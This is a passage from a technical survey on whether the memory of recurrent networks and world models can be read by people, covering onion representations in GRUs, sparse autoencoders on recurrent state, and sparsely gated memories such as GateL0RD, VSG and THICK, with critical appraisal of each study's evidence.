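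Ablation of this kind can show where the network stores a fact that someone has already thought to look for, but it doesn't show how many units have a clear meaning. Even in this study, most of the units that helped to predict sentence structure did not behave in ways that were easy to interpret.

### Facts stored by size instead of direction

Reading one cell at a time fails when a fact is spread over many cells. The usual remedy is a linear probe, which searches for a direction, meaning a weighted sum of cells that rises and falls with the fact. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small GRUs in which linear probes also fail, although the networks store and use the information.

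They gave GRUs a sequence of one to nine random symbols from a set of 30, followed by a marker, after which the network had to repeat the sequence. While repeating it, the network received each of its outputs as the next input. They trained networks with memories of 48 to 1,024 numbers on a million sequences. All learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake. So the memory at the marker must contain the symbols and their order.

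They first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. To test this, they learned a rotation of the memory and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then swapped parts of the memory between sequences. Suppose the network has read "p d q c" in one run and "b m a k" in another. If the hypothesis holds, copying the dimensions for positions 1 and 3 from the second memory into the first should make the network repeat "b d a c".

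The swaps worked in the largest networks and almost never in the small ones. Swaps based on a second hypothesis, that pairs of neighbouring symbols have their own subspaces in the memory, worked in the medium-sized networks but not in the two smallest. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Size of memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
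| Repeats the sequence without error | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Intervention: a subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Intervention: a subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Intervention: a magnitude for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The idea for the last row came from the update gates. In a network with 1,024 numbers in its memory, different gates closed sharply at different positions. Each closing gate froze part of the memory, which kept the symbol it had just received. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the memory at a smaller scale than the one before.

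Decimal digits work in a similar way. If the memory is a single number and the symbols are digits, the network stores 3, 7 and 2 by adding 3 × 1, 7 × 0.1 and 2 × 0.01, which gives 3.72. It reads out the largest part, 3, and subtracts it. This leaves 0.72, where 7 is now the largest part. A real GRU does this with a vector for each symbol, and it can subtract the first symbol because it receives its own output as its next input. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

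A linear probe can't recover the second digit from 3.72. It multiplies the memory by a weight and adds a constant, so its output can only rise or fall steadily as the memory grows, but the second digit runs from 0 to 9 and starts again each time the first digit goes up by one. With a larger memory, the probe can combine 64 numbers, but every direction still mixes several layers of the onion.

To change a symbol in an onion, one adds the difference between the new symbol and the old, scaled for the position. Changing the 7 to a 4 in the example means adding 0.1 × (4 − 7), or −0.3, which gives 3.42. The intervention on the real networks has the same form:

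h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

Here h is the memory, E gives the learned vector for a symbol, and sⱼ is the learned scale for position j, which changes mainly exponentially from one position to the next. This made the network with 64 numbers repeat the altered sequence 87% of the time. A control version without the learned exponential and linear changes in scale did so 21% of the time.

Csordás and colleagues also trained probes to read the sequence from these memories of 64 numbers. A linear probe failed, as did a probe with a hidden layer and a GRU that did not receive its own outputs. The probes that succeeded removed each symbol before reading the next, and one designed for onions was about 98% accurate. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a memory lacks a fact, and a more powerful probe may also fail if its design doesn't suit the way the memory stores that fact.

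The last row of the table shows that an intervention can succeed without establishing how a network stores its memory. With 512 numbers, the intervention based on subspaces worked 91% of the time and the one based on magnitudes worked 95% of the time, although the gates of the large networks suggest separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaling can imitate those gates closely enough because the gates also close in order.

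How often this happens outside the repeat task is an open question. The contents of an onion can be retrieved only in order or in reverse, so it would suit a record of the agent's route better than a record of the key, which the model may need at any door. Only the two smallest networks relied on an onion alone, but the deciding factor is probably the size of the memory relative to what it has to hold. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far too many for a memory of 64 numbers to give each its own dimension. The GRU in the 200-million-parameter DreamerV3 has 8,192 numbers, but it has to keep track of much more than nine symbols. Csordás and colleagues did not test world models, and they only suspect that LSTMs would learn the same solution.

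### Sparse autoencoders on recurrent memory

A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, searches for many directions at once without anyone naming the facts first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a vector from a long list of learned patterns, called features, using only a few each time. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning even where each cell has several. An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents a feature as a direction, so it would probably have trouble with an onion representation too.

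Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to recurrent language models such as Mamba, but often to a vector other than the memory. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trains a 12,288-feature autoencoder on Mamba-130m and compares it with a 32,768-feature one for Pythia-70m, a transformer. The Mamba autoencoder takes as input the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next. Its features may reflect what the model has just read from memory, but the autoencoder does not read the state that Mamba carries from word to word. *Towards Universality* (2024) also compares a small Mamba with a Pythia model.

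*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies the recurrent state itself. Its main test model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, contains a type of gated recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Each layer has 16 heads, parallel units that each store a matrix of 16,384 numbers. At each word, a head scales its matrix down with a forget gate and adds a matrix called a write, which is the product of two vectors. Young's autoencoder learns features of the same shape as a write, so one feature can replace one write.

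For each test, Young replaced a write with its most active feature, let the model continue and compared its predictions with the original ones. Replacing the write with the feature brought the predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The same test on a version of Mamba-2 gave 88.1%.

Those percentages measure whether a feature can replace part of the memory. A feature could do that without meaning anything to a person, so the percentages are not a share of readable features. Of the 2,048 features for the main head, 316 were active on test text. Young gives three of them as named examples. One is active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, one on pieces of a name just introduced in the text, and one in the middle of factual statements. These examples were chosen, like the quote cells of 2015, so we can't use them to estimate what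 share of the 316 has a clear meaning.

The method does explain how a stored item affects later predictions. For a small added feature, Young estimates the change in the model's score for a candidate word as

change in score ≈ G × ⟨w, q⟩ × ⟨v, u⟩

The feature consists of the vectors v and w. G is the product of the forget gates since the addition, so it measures how much of the feature is left. ⟨w, q⟩ measures how well the feature matches what the model is looking up (q), and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how strongly the retrieved content favours the candidate word (u). Every quantity comes from an ordinary run of the model. For eight features, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes. Such a simple sum doesn't work for a GRU, because part of its old memory passes through a tanh function at every step, so the effect of a change depends on everything else in the memory.

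Young also used the formula to steer the model. Adding a chosen pattern at three consecutive positions, at three times the usual strength, raised the share of continuations containing unlikely words from a third to all of them. This is good evidence that the formula captures how the memory affects the output. But the replacement test did no better than chance on the tested head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, and steering failed on Mamba-2.

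The individual features are less stable than these results suggest. When Young retrained the autoencoder on the same language model's memory from a different random seed, about the same number of features appeared in each broad class, but fewer than 1% of the individual features had a close match in the other run. Two researchers could therefore apply the same method to the same memory and get almost entirely different lists of features, with no obvious reason to prefer either list.

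## Does a gate that can close completely make memory readable?

Ordinary GRU and LSTM gates use the sigmoid function σ, so they never close completely. If a gate stays at 0.047, about 9% of a stored number is left after 50 steps. The rest of what the memory then holds comes from the candidate values of those 50 steps, with the latest ones counting most.

How much this blurs a record depends on the candidates. Suppose a memory number is 0.9 after the agent picks up the key and 0 otherwise, and that unrelated candidates then vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fifty steps later, the key makes a difference of 0.08, and the candidates have added random variation of about the same size. Even with the best threshold on that number, a person would misjudge whether the agent had picked up the key about 30% of the time.

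A trained GRU can leak much less than this by pushing its gates closer to 0, and the LSTM cell that tracked a quotation for about 230 characters had ordinary gates. So leakage alone doesn't make a memory unreadable, but ordinary training doesn't push the network to keep a number constant when small changes do no harm.

*Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (Gumbsch, Butz and Martius, 2021) introduced GateL0RD (Gated L₀ Regularized Dynamics), a recurrent network whose gates can close completely and whose training penalises every gate that opens. The design is based on the assumption that many hidden factors in the physical world stay constant for long periods and change at separate moments, as when someone takes a key out of a pocket.

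### How GateL0RD updates its memory

Each step takes four lines:

sₜ = g(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) + ε

Λ(sₜ) = max(0, tanh(sₜ))

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + Λ(sₜ) ⊙ (r(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) − hₜ₋₁)

ŷₜ = p(xₜ, hₜ) ⊙ o(xₜ, hₜ)

Here g, r, p and o are small neural networks. g computes an input for each gate, and ε is random noise used only in training. The second line turns each gate input into a gate value, which is exactly 0 whenever the input is 0 or less. The third line is the GRU's blend written another way, with r computing the candidate. The last line computes the prediction.

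Suppose one memory number is 0.9 and its candidate is 0.1. If s = −0.4, then tanh(s) is −0.38, the gate is 0, and the number stays at exactly 0.9. A sigmoid gate with the same input would be 0.40 and would move the number to 0.58. If s = 0.5, GateL0RD's gate is tanh(0.5) = 0.462, and the new value is

0.9 + 0.462 × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.530

The number then stays at 0.530 until its gate opens again. GateL0RD's memory therefore changes only at distinct moments, but its values are continuous. A person can see exactly when the number changed, but many other combinations of old value, candidate and gate would also give 0.530.

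A gate that could only keep a number or fully replace it would avoid these mixtures. Gumbsch and colleagues tried one on a billiard ball prediction task, and the network predicted less accurately than it did with the gate above. They think the network benefits from blending old and new values.

The training loss adds a price for each open gate:

loss = prediction error + λ × number of open gates

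Both terms run over all steps of a sequence, and λ is the penalty weight. L₀ counts the nonzero entries in a vector, in this case the changes in memory from one step to the next. A tiny adjustment adds as much to the penalty as a complete replacement. The penalty therefore favors one large change when something happens and none in between. It would be useless with sigmoid gates, because they are never exactly 0 and every number would count as changed at every step.

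A network learns by following the slope of its loss, but a penalty that counts open gates has a slope of zero. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the gate still counts as one open gate, so the penalty doesn't change. Gumbsch and colleagues work around this with the straight-through estimator, which counts open gates normally when computing the loss but treats the count as a straight line with slope 1 when computing the weight changes. At s = 0.5, the penalty then pushes the gate input down with a strength of λ × (1 − 0.462²), or about 0.79λ. The gate stays open only if opening it improves predictions enough to offset this push.

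A closed gate gets no gradient, because its value stays at 0 for any small change in s. The noise, which has variance 0.1, gives it some chance to reopen during training. A gate whose input would be −0.2 without noise opens in about 26% of training steps, while one at −1 opens in fewer than 0.1%. In an experiment on the billiard task with λ = 0.01, more noise led to fewer gate openings and no noticeable loss of accuracy. Gates probably open less often because noise keeps opening those with inputs just below 0, and training penalizes these accidental openings.

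How the output is computed also affects what the memory contains. A GRU's output is its memory, so a GRU with a constant memory would give the same output at every step. GateL0RD computes its output from both the memory and the current input, so if the agent's position is visible, the network can use it without storing it. GateL0RD can still store visible facts, but doing so incurs a penalty that reading them from the input does not.

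### Billiards

Gumbsch and colleagues examined GateL0RD's memory in three simulated tasks. In each, GateL0RD learned to predict how the observation would change, so it acted as a small world model without rewards. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random seeds.

In the billiard task, a ball rolls across a table with little friction. The network sees the ball's first two positions and has to predict the next 50. Its memory holds eight numbers. The hidden factor is the ball's velocity, which changes mainly when the ball hits a wall. The table shows how the penalty weight affected predictions and memory. The last column describes one plotted sequence.

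| Penalty weight λ | Prediction error | Memory numbers that change per sequence, on average | Numbers used for velocity in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to the lowest | Fewer than 6 | 5 |
| 0.001 | Lowest | – | 3 |
| 0.01 | Close to the lowest | About 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | Higher | Fewer than at 0.01 | – |

A higher penalty weight also made the gates open less often. Even without a penalty, gates opened less than half the time by the end of training. Gumbsch and colleagues explain that some gates close by chance during training and stay shut if they don't help lower the loss.

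With λ = 0.01, two memory numbers changed near collisions in the example and stayed constant otherwise. Gumbsch and colleagues interpret them as the ball's horizontal and vertical velocity. The plotted GRU and LSTM memories also changed more near collisions, but many of their numbers kept changing throughout the sequence. These plots came from single-layer networks for a fair comparison, since the more accurate three-layer GRUs and LSTMs had three times as many memory numbers.

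The table also shows that letting gates close completely isn't enough to make memory readable. With λ = 0, the gates could close, but the example network used five numbers to store two velocities, and several changed at each collision. With λ = 0.001, each collision changed a different number, even when two bounces both reversed the vertical velocity. A person would need to know the order of the collisions to interpret that memory.

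The penalty favours a memory that keeps each fact in its own number, because changing one fact then opens fewer gates. If the ball hits a side wall and only its horizontal velocity changes, a memory with a separate number for each velocity opens one gate, while a memory that mixes the two, like the mixed codes in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, has to open two. But this argument depends on the two facts changing at different times. If the agent always picked up the key and a lamp together, the memory with the lowest penalty would use a single number for both.

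On average, two numbers change. Gumbsch and colleagues say only that this "hints" that one is horizontal velocity and the other vertical, and the average doesn't show that they are. A stronger test would measure how well each number predicts each velocity over thousands of new sequences.

### A remote-controlled robot

In the second task, Robot Remote Control, an agent moves around a room. Once it reaches a computer, its actions also move a robot in another room. The network's input includes both positions but not whether the agent controls the robot. In the plotted sequences, one of the eight memory numbers changed when control began and the others stayed constant. In a sequence where the agent never reached the computer, the memory did not change.

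Gumbsch and colleagues also counted gate openings across all test sequences with random actions. At least one gate opened at 97.8% of the steps where control began and at 8.9% of all other steps. They conclude that GateL0RD mostly updates its memory when the hidden state changes.

That conclusion looks weaker because the event is rare. Control began in half of the sequences, and each sequence lasted 50 steps, so control began at about 1 step in 100. In 1,000 steps, a gate would open at nearly all of the 10 steps where control began, but also at about 88 others. Someone who took every open gate as the start of control would therefore be right only about one time in ten. However, the count ignores the size of the openings, so the extra ones may have changed the memory very little. If so, the value of the right memory number could still be a good guide to whether the agent has control.

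There is better evidence that GateL0RD keeps irrelevant facts out of its memory. In the training data, the agent's movements grew larger over time, a pattern that had no effect on how the environment worked. Gumbsch and colleagues tested the networks on sequences without this pattern. The table gives the average squared prediction error.

| Network | Same pattern as in training | Pattern removed |
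|---|---|---|
| GateL0RD | 0.00015 | 0.0011 |
| GRU | 0.00030 | 0.0118 |
| LSTM | 0.00018 | 0.0173 |
| Clockwork RNN | 0.00056 | 0.0331 |

GateL0RD's error rose about sevenfold, the GRU's about fortyfold and the LSTM's nearly a hundredfold. Tuning the other networks' learning rates for the new sequences narrowed the gap but did not close it. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that the GRU and LSTM also stored visible facts such as past actions. The Clockwork RNN updates parts of its memory on a fixed schedule. Its high error suggests that rare updates help little unless they come at the right moments.

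They also tested sigmoid gates with a penalty on the size of the gate values instead of the number of open gates. These networks had even lower errors on sequences with the training pattern, but their errors rose sharply on sequences without that pattern, much like those of the GRU and LSTM. So making gates small did not have the same effect as making most of them exactly zero. The experiment did not test whether the resulting memories were harder to read.

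### Grasping an object

In the third task, a simulated robot arm picks up a box. Gumbsch and colleagues removed velocities and the box's rotation from the observation, and gave each network a memory of 16 numbers. For this analysis, they kept only sequences in which the gripper grasped and lifted the box.

GateL0RD changed its memory around when it predicted the grasp, then kept it constant while the arm carried the box. Either one or three dimensions of the memory changed, depending on the example. The paper's main text describes "object transportation" as encoded in one dimension, but the examples with three show that training does not reliably produce this.

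In all the training sequences, the gripper first touched the box at step 5. A memory change at step 5 could therefore mean "the gripper has the box" or "five steps have passed", just as m₁ in the earlier example could mean having the key or having visited the storeroom. Sequences in which the grasp came between steps 6 and 10 help separate these meanings. All networks made much larger errors on these sequences, but GateL0RD's error rose less than the others'. Its memory therefore seems to depend less on timing, but the test doesn't show that it records only the grasp.

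### How easily can people read GateL0RD's memory?

Gumbsch and colleagues claim that people can easily interpret these states. Their evidence is mostly plots that they interpreted themselves, with no outside readers, and the supplement shows only two random seeds for the robot tasks. The paper also reports no experiment that changes a memory number to see whether predictions change accordingly. An obvious test would be to switch the control number on while the agent is far from the computer and check whether the network predicts that the robot will move.

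The plots also leave out part of the memory, because they show each number relative to its value at the start of the sequence. A separate network sets that starting value from the first observation or two. In the billiard task, this network can compute the ball's initial velocity from two positions and write it into all eight numbers without penalty, because the penalty applies only to later changes. If the ball never hits anything, the plot shows only flat lines at zero, although the memory must contain the ball's velocity. So a person can use these plots to see when the velocity changed, but not what it is.

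All three tasks have few hidden factors, and those factors rarely change. Gumbsch and colleagues also used GateL0RD in harder tasks that would have been good tests of readability, but they did not show its memory in those tasks. In one, Shepherd, a sheep disappears behind a wall, and the network has to store its horizontal position for more than 30 steps. GateL0RD was the only network that reliably predicted where the sheep would reappear. Other tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. In one of them, an agent must pick up a key to open a locked door. An agent with GateL0RD generally learned the MiniGrid tasks faster than one with an LSTM. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that it learned more quickly to store facts such as whether it had picked up a key, but they did not check its 64 memory numbers for this information.

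The penalty can also increase error when hidden factors change continuously. In another robot-arm experiment, the training data included pushing, sliding and flicking as well as grasping, in sequences of 50 steps. GateL0RD had a slightly higher error than the GRU, LSTM and ungated network with λ = 0.001, but a slightly lower error than all three with no penalty. Gumbsch and colleagues believe the difference came from the hand's velocity, which a separate controller adjusts several times within each step. Frequent memory updates help to track such a quantity, so discouraging them makes the memory steadier but less accurate.

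Accuracy fell only slightly here, but the loss of readability may be larger. When a memory changes at every step, the timing of its changes no longer points to any particular moment, and a person would have to interpret its values instead.

### Memory changes as boundaries between events

A later paper, *Developing hierarchical anticipations via neural network-based event segmentation* (Gumbsch, Adam and colleagues, 2022), gives more systematic evidence about when the memory changes. It aims to model how infants learn to look at the goal of an action before the action ends. The researchers put GateL0RD inside a model of the robot arm that predicts both the next observation and the arm's next action. They trained ten networks from different random seeds, each with a GateL0RD memory of 16 numbers.

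The arm followed three kinds of script, each 25 steps long. It could grasp an object and carry it to a goal, point at the goal, or stretch out in one direction. With a penalty weight of 1, GateL0RD predicted as accurately as a GRU version of the model while making only about four changes to single memory numbers per sequence. (This penalty weight isn't comparable with those of 2021, because the prediction error is on a different scale.)

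In an example of the grasping script, the memory changed when the hand reached the object, when the fingers had closed around it and when the object arrived at the goal. These changes separated four periods of constant memory, which Gumbsch and colleagues call reaching, grasping, transporting and holding. In an example of pointing, the memory changed when the hand reached the goal. The number that changed here also changed when the hand reached the object in grasping, so it may indicate that the hand has reached its target. The memory did not clearly change during stretching.

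To check this beyond single examples, they trained a second network to predict the observation at the next gate opening. If gates opened at random, this network could not predict a specific hand position. At step 2 of the grasping script, it predicted that the hand would be near the object, and the predictions of all ten trained networks overlapped closely. Gates therefore opened in about the same situation across random seeds, even if the memory values involved were different.

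The pointing result is less informative. The second network's predictions also put the hand at the goal, but the training procedure treated the last step of every sequence as a gate opening. The hand ends a pointing sequence at the goal, so the second network could have learned this prediction even if no gate had opened on arrival. The grasping result doesn't have this problem, because the hand ends that sequence far from where it picked up the object.

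The scripts make these boundaries unusually easy to find, because the arm slows down near each target and then begins a different movement. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeated the test on noisier recordings in which a planning program moved the object in many ways. The model predicted observations better than the GRU version but actions worse. In a grasping example, the memory now changed strongly when the hand grasped the object and when the object reached the goal, two moments instead of the earlier three. Across all ten seeds, the second network still predicted that the hand would be near the object when the gate next opened.

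The model also reproduced the infant behaviour that the study set out to explain. When it could choose what to observe clearly, it learned to turn from the hand to the object before the hand reached it. Infants of 7 and 11 months do the same, while 6-month-olds tend to follow the hand.

### Sparse gates inside Dreamer

GateL0RD's readable examples come from memories of 8 or 16 numbers, in networks that receive coordinates instead of images. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (Jain, Sujit and colleagues, 2022) tried a similar idea in a much larger model. Its method, Variational Sparse Gating (VSG), changes the GRU in DreamerV2, which learns from images, and gives the GRU 1,024 memory numbers.

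In VSG, the update gate's sigmoid value becomes a probability. If it is 0.2, the model replaces the old number with the candidate 20% of the time and copies the old number exactly the other 80%:

uₜ ~ Bernoulli(ũₜ)

hₜ = uₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ + (1 − uₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁

Here ũₜ is the probability that the gate opens, and uₜ is either 0 or 1. VSG never blends old and new values, so each number keeps its exact value until the model replaces it.

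However, its penalty has a different target from GateL0RD's. It pulls each gate's probability of opening towards a fixed value, 0.3 in one environment and 0.4 in the others. With a target of 0.3, the penalty for one gate is 0 at that probability, about 0.36 if the gate is certain to stay shut and about 1.20 if it is certain to open (before the model multiplies these values by 0.1). Keeping one fact in memory for a long time therefore adds to the penalty at every step, because the gate has to stay shut.

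If every gate opened with a probability of 0.3, the model would replace about 307 of its 1,024 numbers at each step, and only 3% would last ten steps. The trained gates can depart from this target when doing so improves predictions, and Jain and colleagues do not report how long individual numbers last. But with hundreds of replacements per step, a person would have no clear moment to look at, unlike in the event study, where there were four changes per sequence.

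VSG seems to help Dreamer retain information. Jain and colleagues built an environment in which an agent sees only its surroundings and has to push five objects into a goal area. In the basic version, the DreamerV2 agent failed to score 14.67% of the objects it had seen, compared with 1.38% for the VSG agent. Jain and colleagues suggest that such failures may come from forgetting where objects are, although an agent could also fail because it pushes them badly. They also gave both models 15 images and had them predict the next 35. In their examples, VSG preserved the colours and locations of objects, while DreamerV2 sometimes changed an object's colour or distorted its shape.

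Jain and colleagues also found that VSG did significantly worse on 5 of 9 control tasks without the penalty. However, VSG did worse than DreamerV2 on the Atari games *Seaquest* and *Ms. Pac-Man*.

None of this made the memory readable. Jain and colleagues state that VSG's latent space is not disentangled, and they list this as a subject for future research. The model has a larger memory than GateL0RD, learns from images and has a penalty that doesn't aim for zero changes, and the study cannot show which of these differences matters most. A useful comparison would train GateL0RD's penalty and VSG's on the same images with memories of the same size. (Gumbsch later put a small GateL0RD memory beside Dreamer's ordinary one, in a world model called THICK.)

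### Later evidence

No independent group appears to have replicated GateL0RD's readability results. The 2022 study of event anticipation supports them with ten seeds and a new kind of test, but its authors include all three designers of GateL0RD, and it uses the same simulated robot arm.

*LpWM* (2026) studies a different kind of sparsity, in which most of a world model's features are zero at any given moment. GateL0RD's memory numbers, by contrast, can all be nonzero as long as they rarely change. One test environment is a flat area divided into zones, each with its own force field. Linear probes identified the agent's zone with near-perfect accuracy using only which features were nonzero. The sizes of the features were a better guide to the agent's exact position. A person could therefore read the general situation from which features are nonzero and the details from their sizes. But the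 zone depends only on where the agent is now, so this result doesn't show whether a person could read a model's record of the past.

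## Can changes in memory mark out situations a person would name?

GateL0RD's readable examples came from small networks that received coordinates. In *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024) tried the same kind of memory in a world model that learns from images. Their model, THICK (Temporal Hierarchies from Invariant Context Kernels), keeps Dreamer's constantly changing memory and adds a GateL0RD memory of 16 numbers, which they call the context. They treat each change in the context as the start of a new situation and train a second, higher-level model to predict what leads to the next one.

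### A slow memory beside a fast one

The lower level of THICK is a modified RSSM. Its state consists of the context c, a GRU memory h of 256 numbers and a categorical state z with 32 variables. At each step:

cₜ = g(aₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁)

hₜ = f(aₜ₋₁, cₜ, hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | cₜ, hₜ, xₜ)

Here g is a GateL0RD cell, f is a GRU, a is the action and x is the image. The model also makes two guesses at z without seeing the current image:

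precise guess: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | cₜ, hₜ)

coarse guess: ẑᶜₜ ~ pᶜ(ẑᶜₜ | aₜ₋₁, cₜ, zₜ₋₁)

One set of output networks then reconstructs the image and reward from the whole state, and another set reconstructs them from c and z alone.

The coarse guess and the second set of outputs form a prediction path that does not use h. Without this path, the model could store everything in h, never change c and so avoid any penalty for opening gates. The path discourages this because it makes the model predict badly unless c holds useful information about the past.

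The training loss is

loss = β_pred L_pred + β_KL L_KL + β_sparse L_sparse

L_pred is the error of both sets of output networks. L_KL measures how far each of the two guesses is from the encoder's distribution for z. L_sparse is the share of context gates that are open. A training sequence of 50 steps has 16 × 50 = 800 gate values, so 20 open gates give an L_sparse of 0.025. Gumbsch and colleagues set the weights of L_pred and L_KL to 1 and adjusted only the weight of L_sparse.

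The coarse path is not fully separate from h, because it receives z, which can carry a trace of the key from h. A record of the key could therefore reach the coarse path without entering c. Even if c does record the key, h may also hold a copy, since no term in the loss removes facts from h once c has them.

### From changes to segments

Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 3 and opens a door at step 5. The context at each step depends on the previous step's action and categorical state, so it changes at steps 4 and 6. Each letter in the table stands for a whole context of 16 numbers.

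| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A | A | A | B | B | C |
| Step of the next change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | – |
| Step the higher level learns to predict | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | – |

The third row follows the rule

τ(t) = the first step τ after t at which cτ ≠ cτ₋₁

A change in any of the 16 numbers, however small, starts a new segment. In tasks where an episode can finish early, the end of the episode also counts as a change.

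From any moment in a segment, the higher level predicts the categorical state and the action just before the next change, along with the time and reward in between. In the example, it learns at step 1 to predict the agent standing on the key and picking it up. Gumbsch and colleagues chose the moment before the change because it is easier to predict. For example, the model can predict an agent standing at a closed door without knowing what the unexplored room behind it looks like. The lower level has already learned how the change affects the context. Since the context stays constant until then, the model can feed the predicted state and action into g to get the next context, and repeat this to jump from change to change.

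### How high-level actions get their meaning

The same moment can lead to different changes in memory. In the test task WandOfDeath, the agent might next attack a monster or leave the room, and a model that makes only one prediction would have to blend the two.

THICK handles this with a one-hot variable A, a list of zeros with a single 1, which works as a label with three possible values in the dungeon tasks and five in the others. Gumbsch and colleagues call these values high-level actions. In training, an encoder sees the current c and z and also the c and z at the next change, and picks a label:

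Aₜ ~ Q(Aₜ | cₜ, zₜ, c_τ₍ₜ₎, z_τ₍ₜ₎)

The predictor receives the label but not the future. Because so few labels are available, the encoder can improve predictions most by giving different labels to different outcomes. The training data doesn't mark attacking and leaving as different events. A second network, P(Âₜ | cₜ, zₜ), learns to estimate each label's probability from the present alone, and it replaces the encoder when the future is unknown.

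A person can learn what a label stands for by having the model draw the situation it predicts for that label. In a robot task, one label produced a picture of grasping a ball and another produced a picture of pushing it. In a task with coloured pads, the labels stood for stepping on different pads.

However, the labels don't keep one meaning throughout a task. Gumbsch and colleagues show this in EscapeRoom, where the agent must use a ring to float over water, swap the ring for a key, push a boulder into the water and leave through a locked door. In their example sequence, the first label meant picking up the ring at step 3 and leaving the level at steps 22 and 26. The third meant pushing the boulder at some steps and stepping in front of the door at another. This is expected from the design, because the predictor also receives c and z, so the same label can lead to different predictions in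 different situations.

Some labels also produced pictures of events that could not happen next. At step 6 the agent was wearing the ring, which makes it too light to push the boulder, but the third label already produced a picture of the agent pushing it. At many other steps the labels produced a copy of the current scene or a blurry average. A list with one fixed meaning per label would therefore fail the one-to-one test, although a person can often read the picture for a given label at a given step.

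### How well do context changes match events?

Most of the matches between context changes and events come from individual sequences that Gumbsch and colleagues plotted and described. The first three tasks below are from MiniHack, a set of grid-based dungeon games where the agent sees two squares in each direction.

| Task | Events at which the context changed |
|---|---|
| KeyRoom | The agent finds the key, picks it up, opens the door or leaves the room |
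| WaterCrossing-Ring | The agent steps on a ring, picks it up or reaches the far shore |
| River | The agent pushes a boulder into the water |
| Door (robot) | The robot grabs the door handle |
| Pusher (robot) | The robot moves the puck |
| VisualPinPadFive | The agent steps on a pad |

People would readily name these events, but not every change has such a clear meaning. In the robot tasks, the context also changed when the arm reached the edge of its workspace, and the randomness in z and in the gates can cause an unexpected change at any time.

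Gumbsch and colleagues also chose a type of moment in advance for each of four MiniHack tasks and measured how often the context changed within one step of it. They ran fully trained agents for 10 sequences and averaged over seven random seeds. In three tasks, the moment was just before the agent picked up an item, and the rate was 97.1% in WaterCrossing-Ring and 91.4% in both KeyRoom and WandOfDeath. In EscapeRoom, they used moments when the agent stood in front of the boulder, and the rate was 88.6%.

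This is much better evidence than chosen plots, but it lacks a comparison with other moments. A change "within one step" can fall on any of three steps. If the context changed at random at 20% of steps, a three-step window would contain a change 49% of the time. Chance alone would produce the reported figures only if the context changed at between 52% and 69% of all steps. That rate is high, but a trained agent in a small room does something important every few steps, so chance could still account for some of the matches.

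The count shows only how often a pickup came with a change, but a person reading the memory needs to know how often a change means a pickup. For example, in the earlier robot-control task, GateL0RD's gates opened nearly every time control started, yet most openings happened at other times. Gumbsch and colleagues plot how often THICK's context changes and how long it stays constant, but they don't sort the changes by what was happening at the time.

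Even a perfect match would not show which part of the event the context records. The network that updates the context receives the agent's last action, so a change after a pickup could record the attempt instead of its success. A researcher could test this by having the agent try to pick something up from an empty square. In VisualPinPad, the image already shows a history of the pads the agent has stepped on, so a change in the context might not record anything hidden.

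### Choosing the sparsity weight

The number of changes depends heavily on β_sparse, the weight of the penalty for opening a gate. Gumbsch and colleagues used 1 for VisualPinPad and for dungeon tasks with a fixed corridor, 10 for the other dungeon tasks and 25 for the robot tasks. They acknowledge that the weight should ideally be tuned for each task, but they found that the same value works well across similar tasks.

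They chose the setting by comparing values on two tasks from each group, partly by task performance and partly by looking at the higher level's predictions. For a new task, they recommend trying values from 1 to 50 and picking one that gives "few, but not too few, context changes". This matters for readability because a person's idea of what the segments should look like had already influenced the model before anyone examined its context. The model still had to find the moments of change itself, but a setting that produced odd segments was less likely to reach the final results.

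Task performance alone would not have reliably shown whether changes in the context marked events. In VisualPinPadFour, with a penalty weight of 0.01, the context changed at most steps, and the higher level learned to predict little more than the next moment. With a weight of 10, the agent learned faster than with weak penalties, but its context stopped changing at some point after it had learned the task, so the context marked no events by the end of training. A weight of 100 suppressed changes early on and hindered learning.

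In the robot Door task, a weight of 5 let the context change at every step, so the higher level could not find useful subgoals. The weight that counts as a weak penalty therefore differs a good deal between environments. A researcher could reasonably tune the weight on known events if they then tested the context on other events, ideally in a new environment with the same weight.

### What a change doesn't tell the reader

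A change in the context shows when something happened, but not what happened. In KeyRoom the context changes on at least four kinds of occasion, so a person who only sees 16 decimals change at step 12 can't tell whether the agent found a key or opened a door. So far, people have worked this out by looking at the image from the same moment, but then they are learning about the scene and not about the numbers.

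Because GateL0RD blends old and new values, the same pickup could leave different numbers in different episodes, and two different events could leave almost the same context. Gumbsch and colleagues do not report a probe that decodes named facts from c, or a comparison of contexts after the same event in different episodes. Both tests would be fairly easy to run in MiniHack, because the game keeps an exact record of what the agent is carrying.

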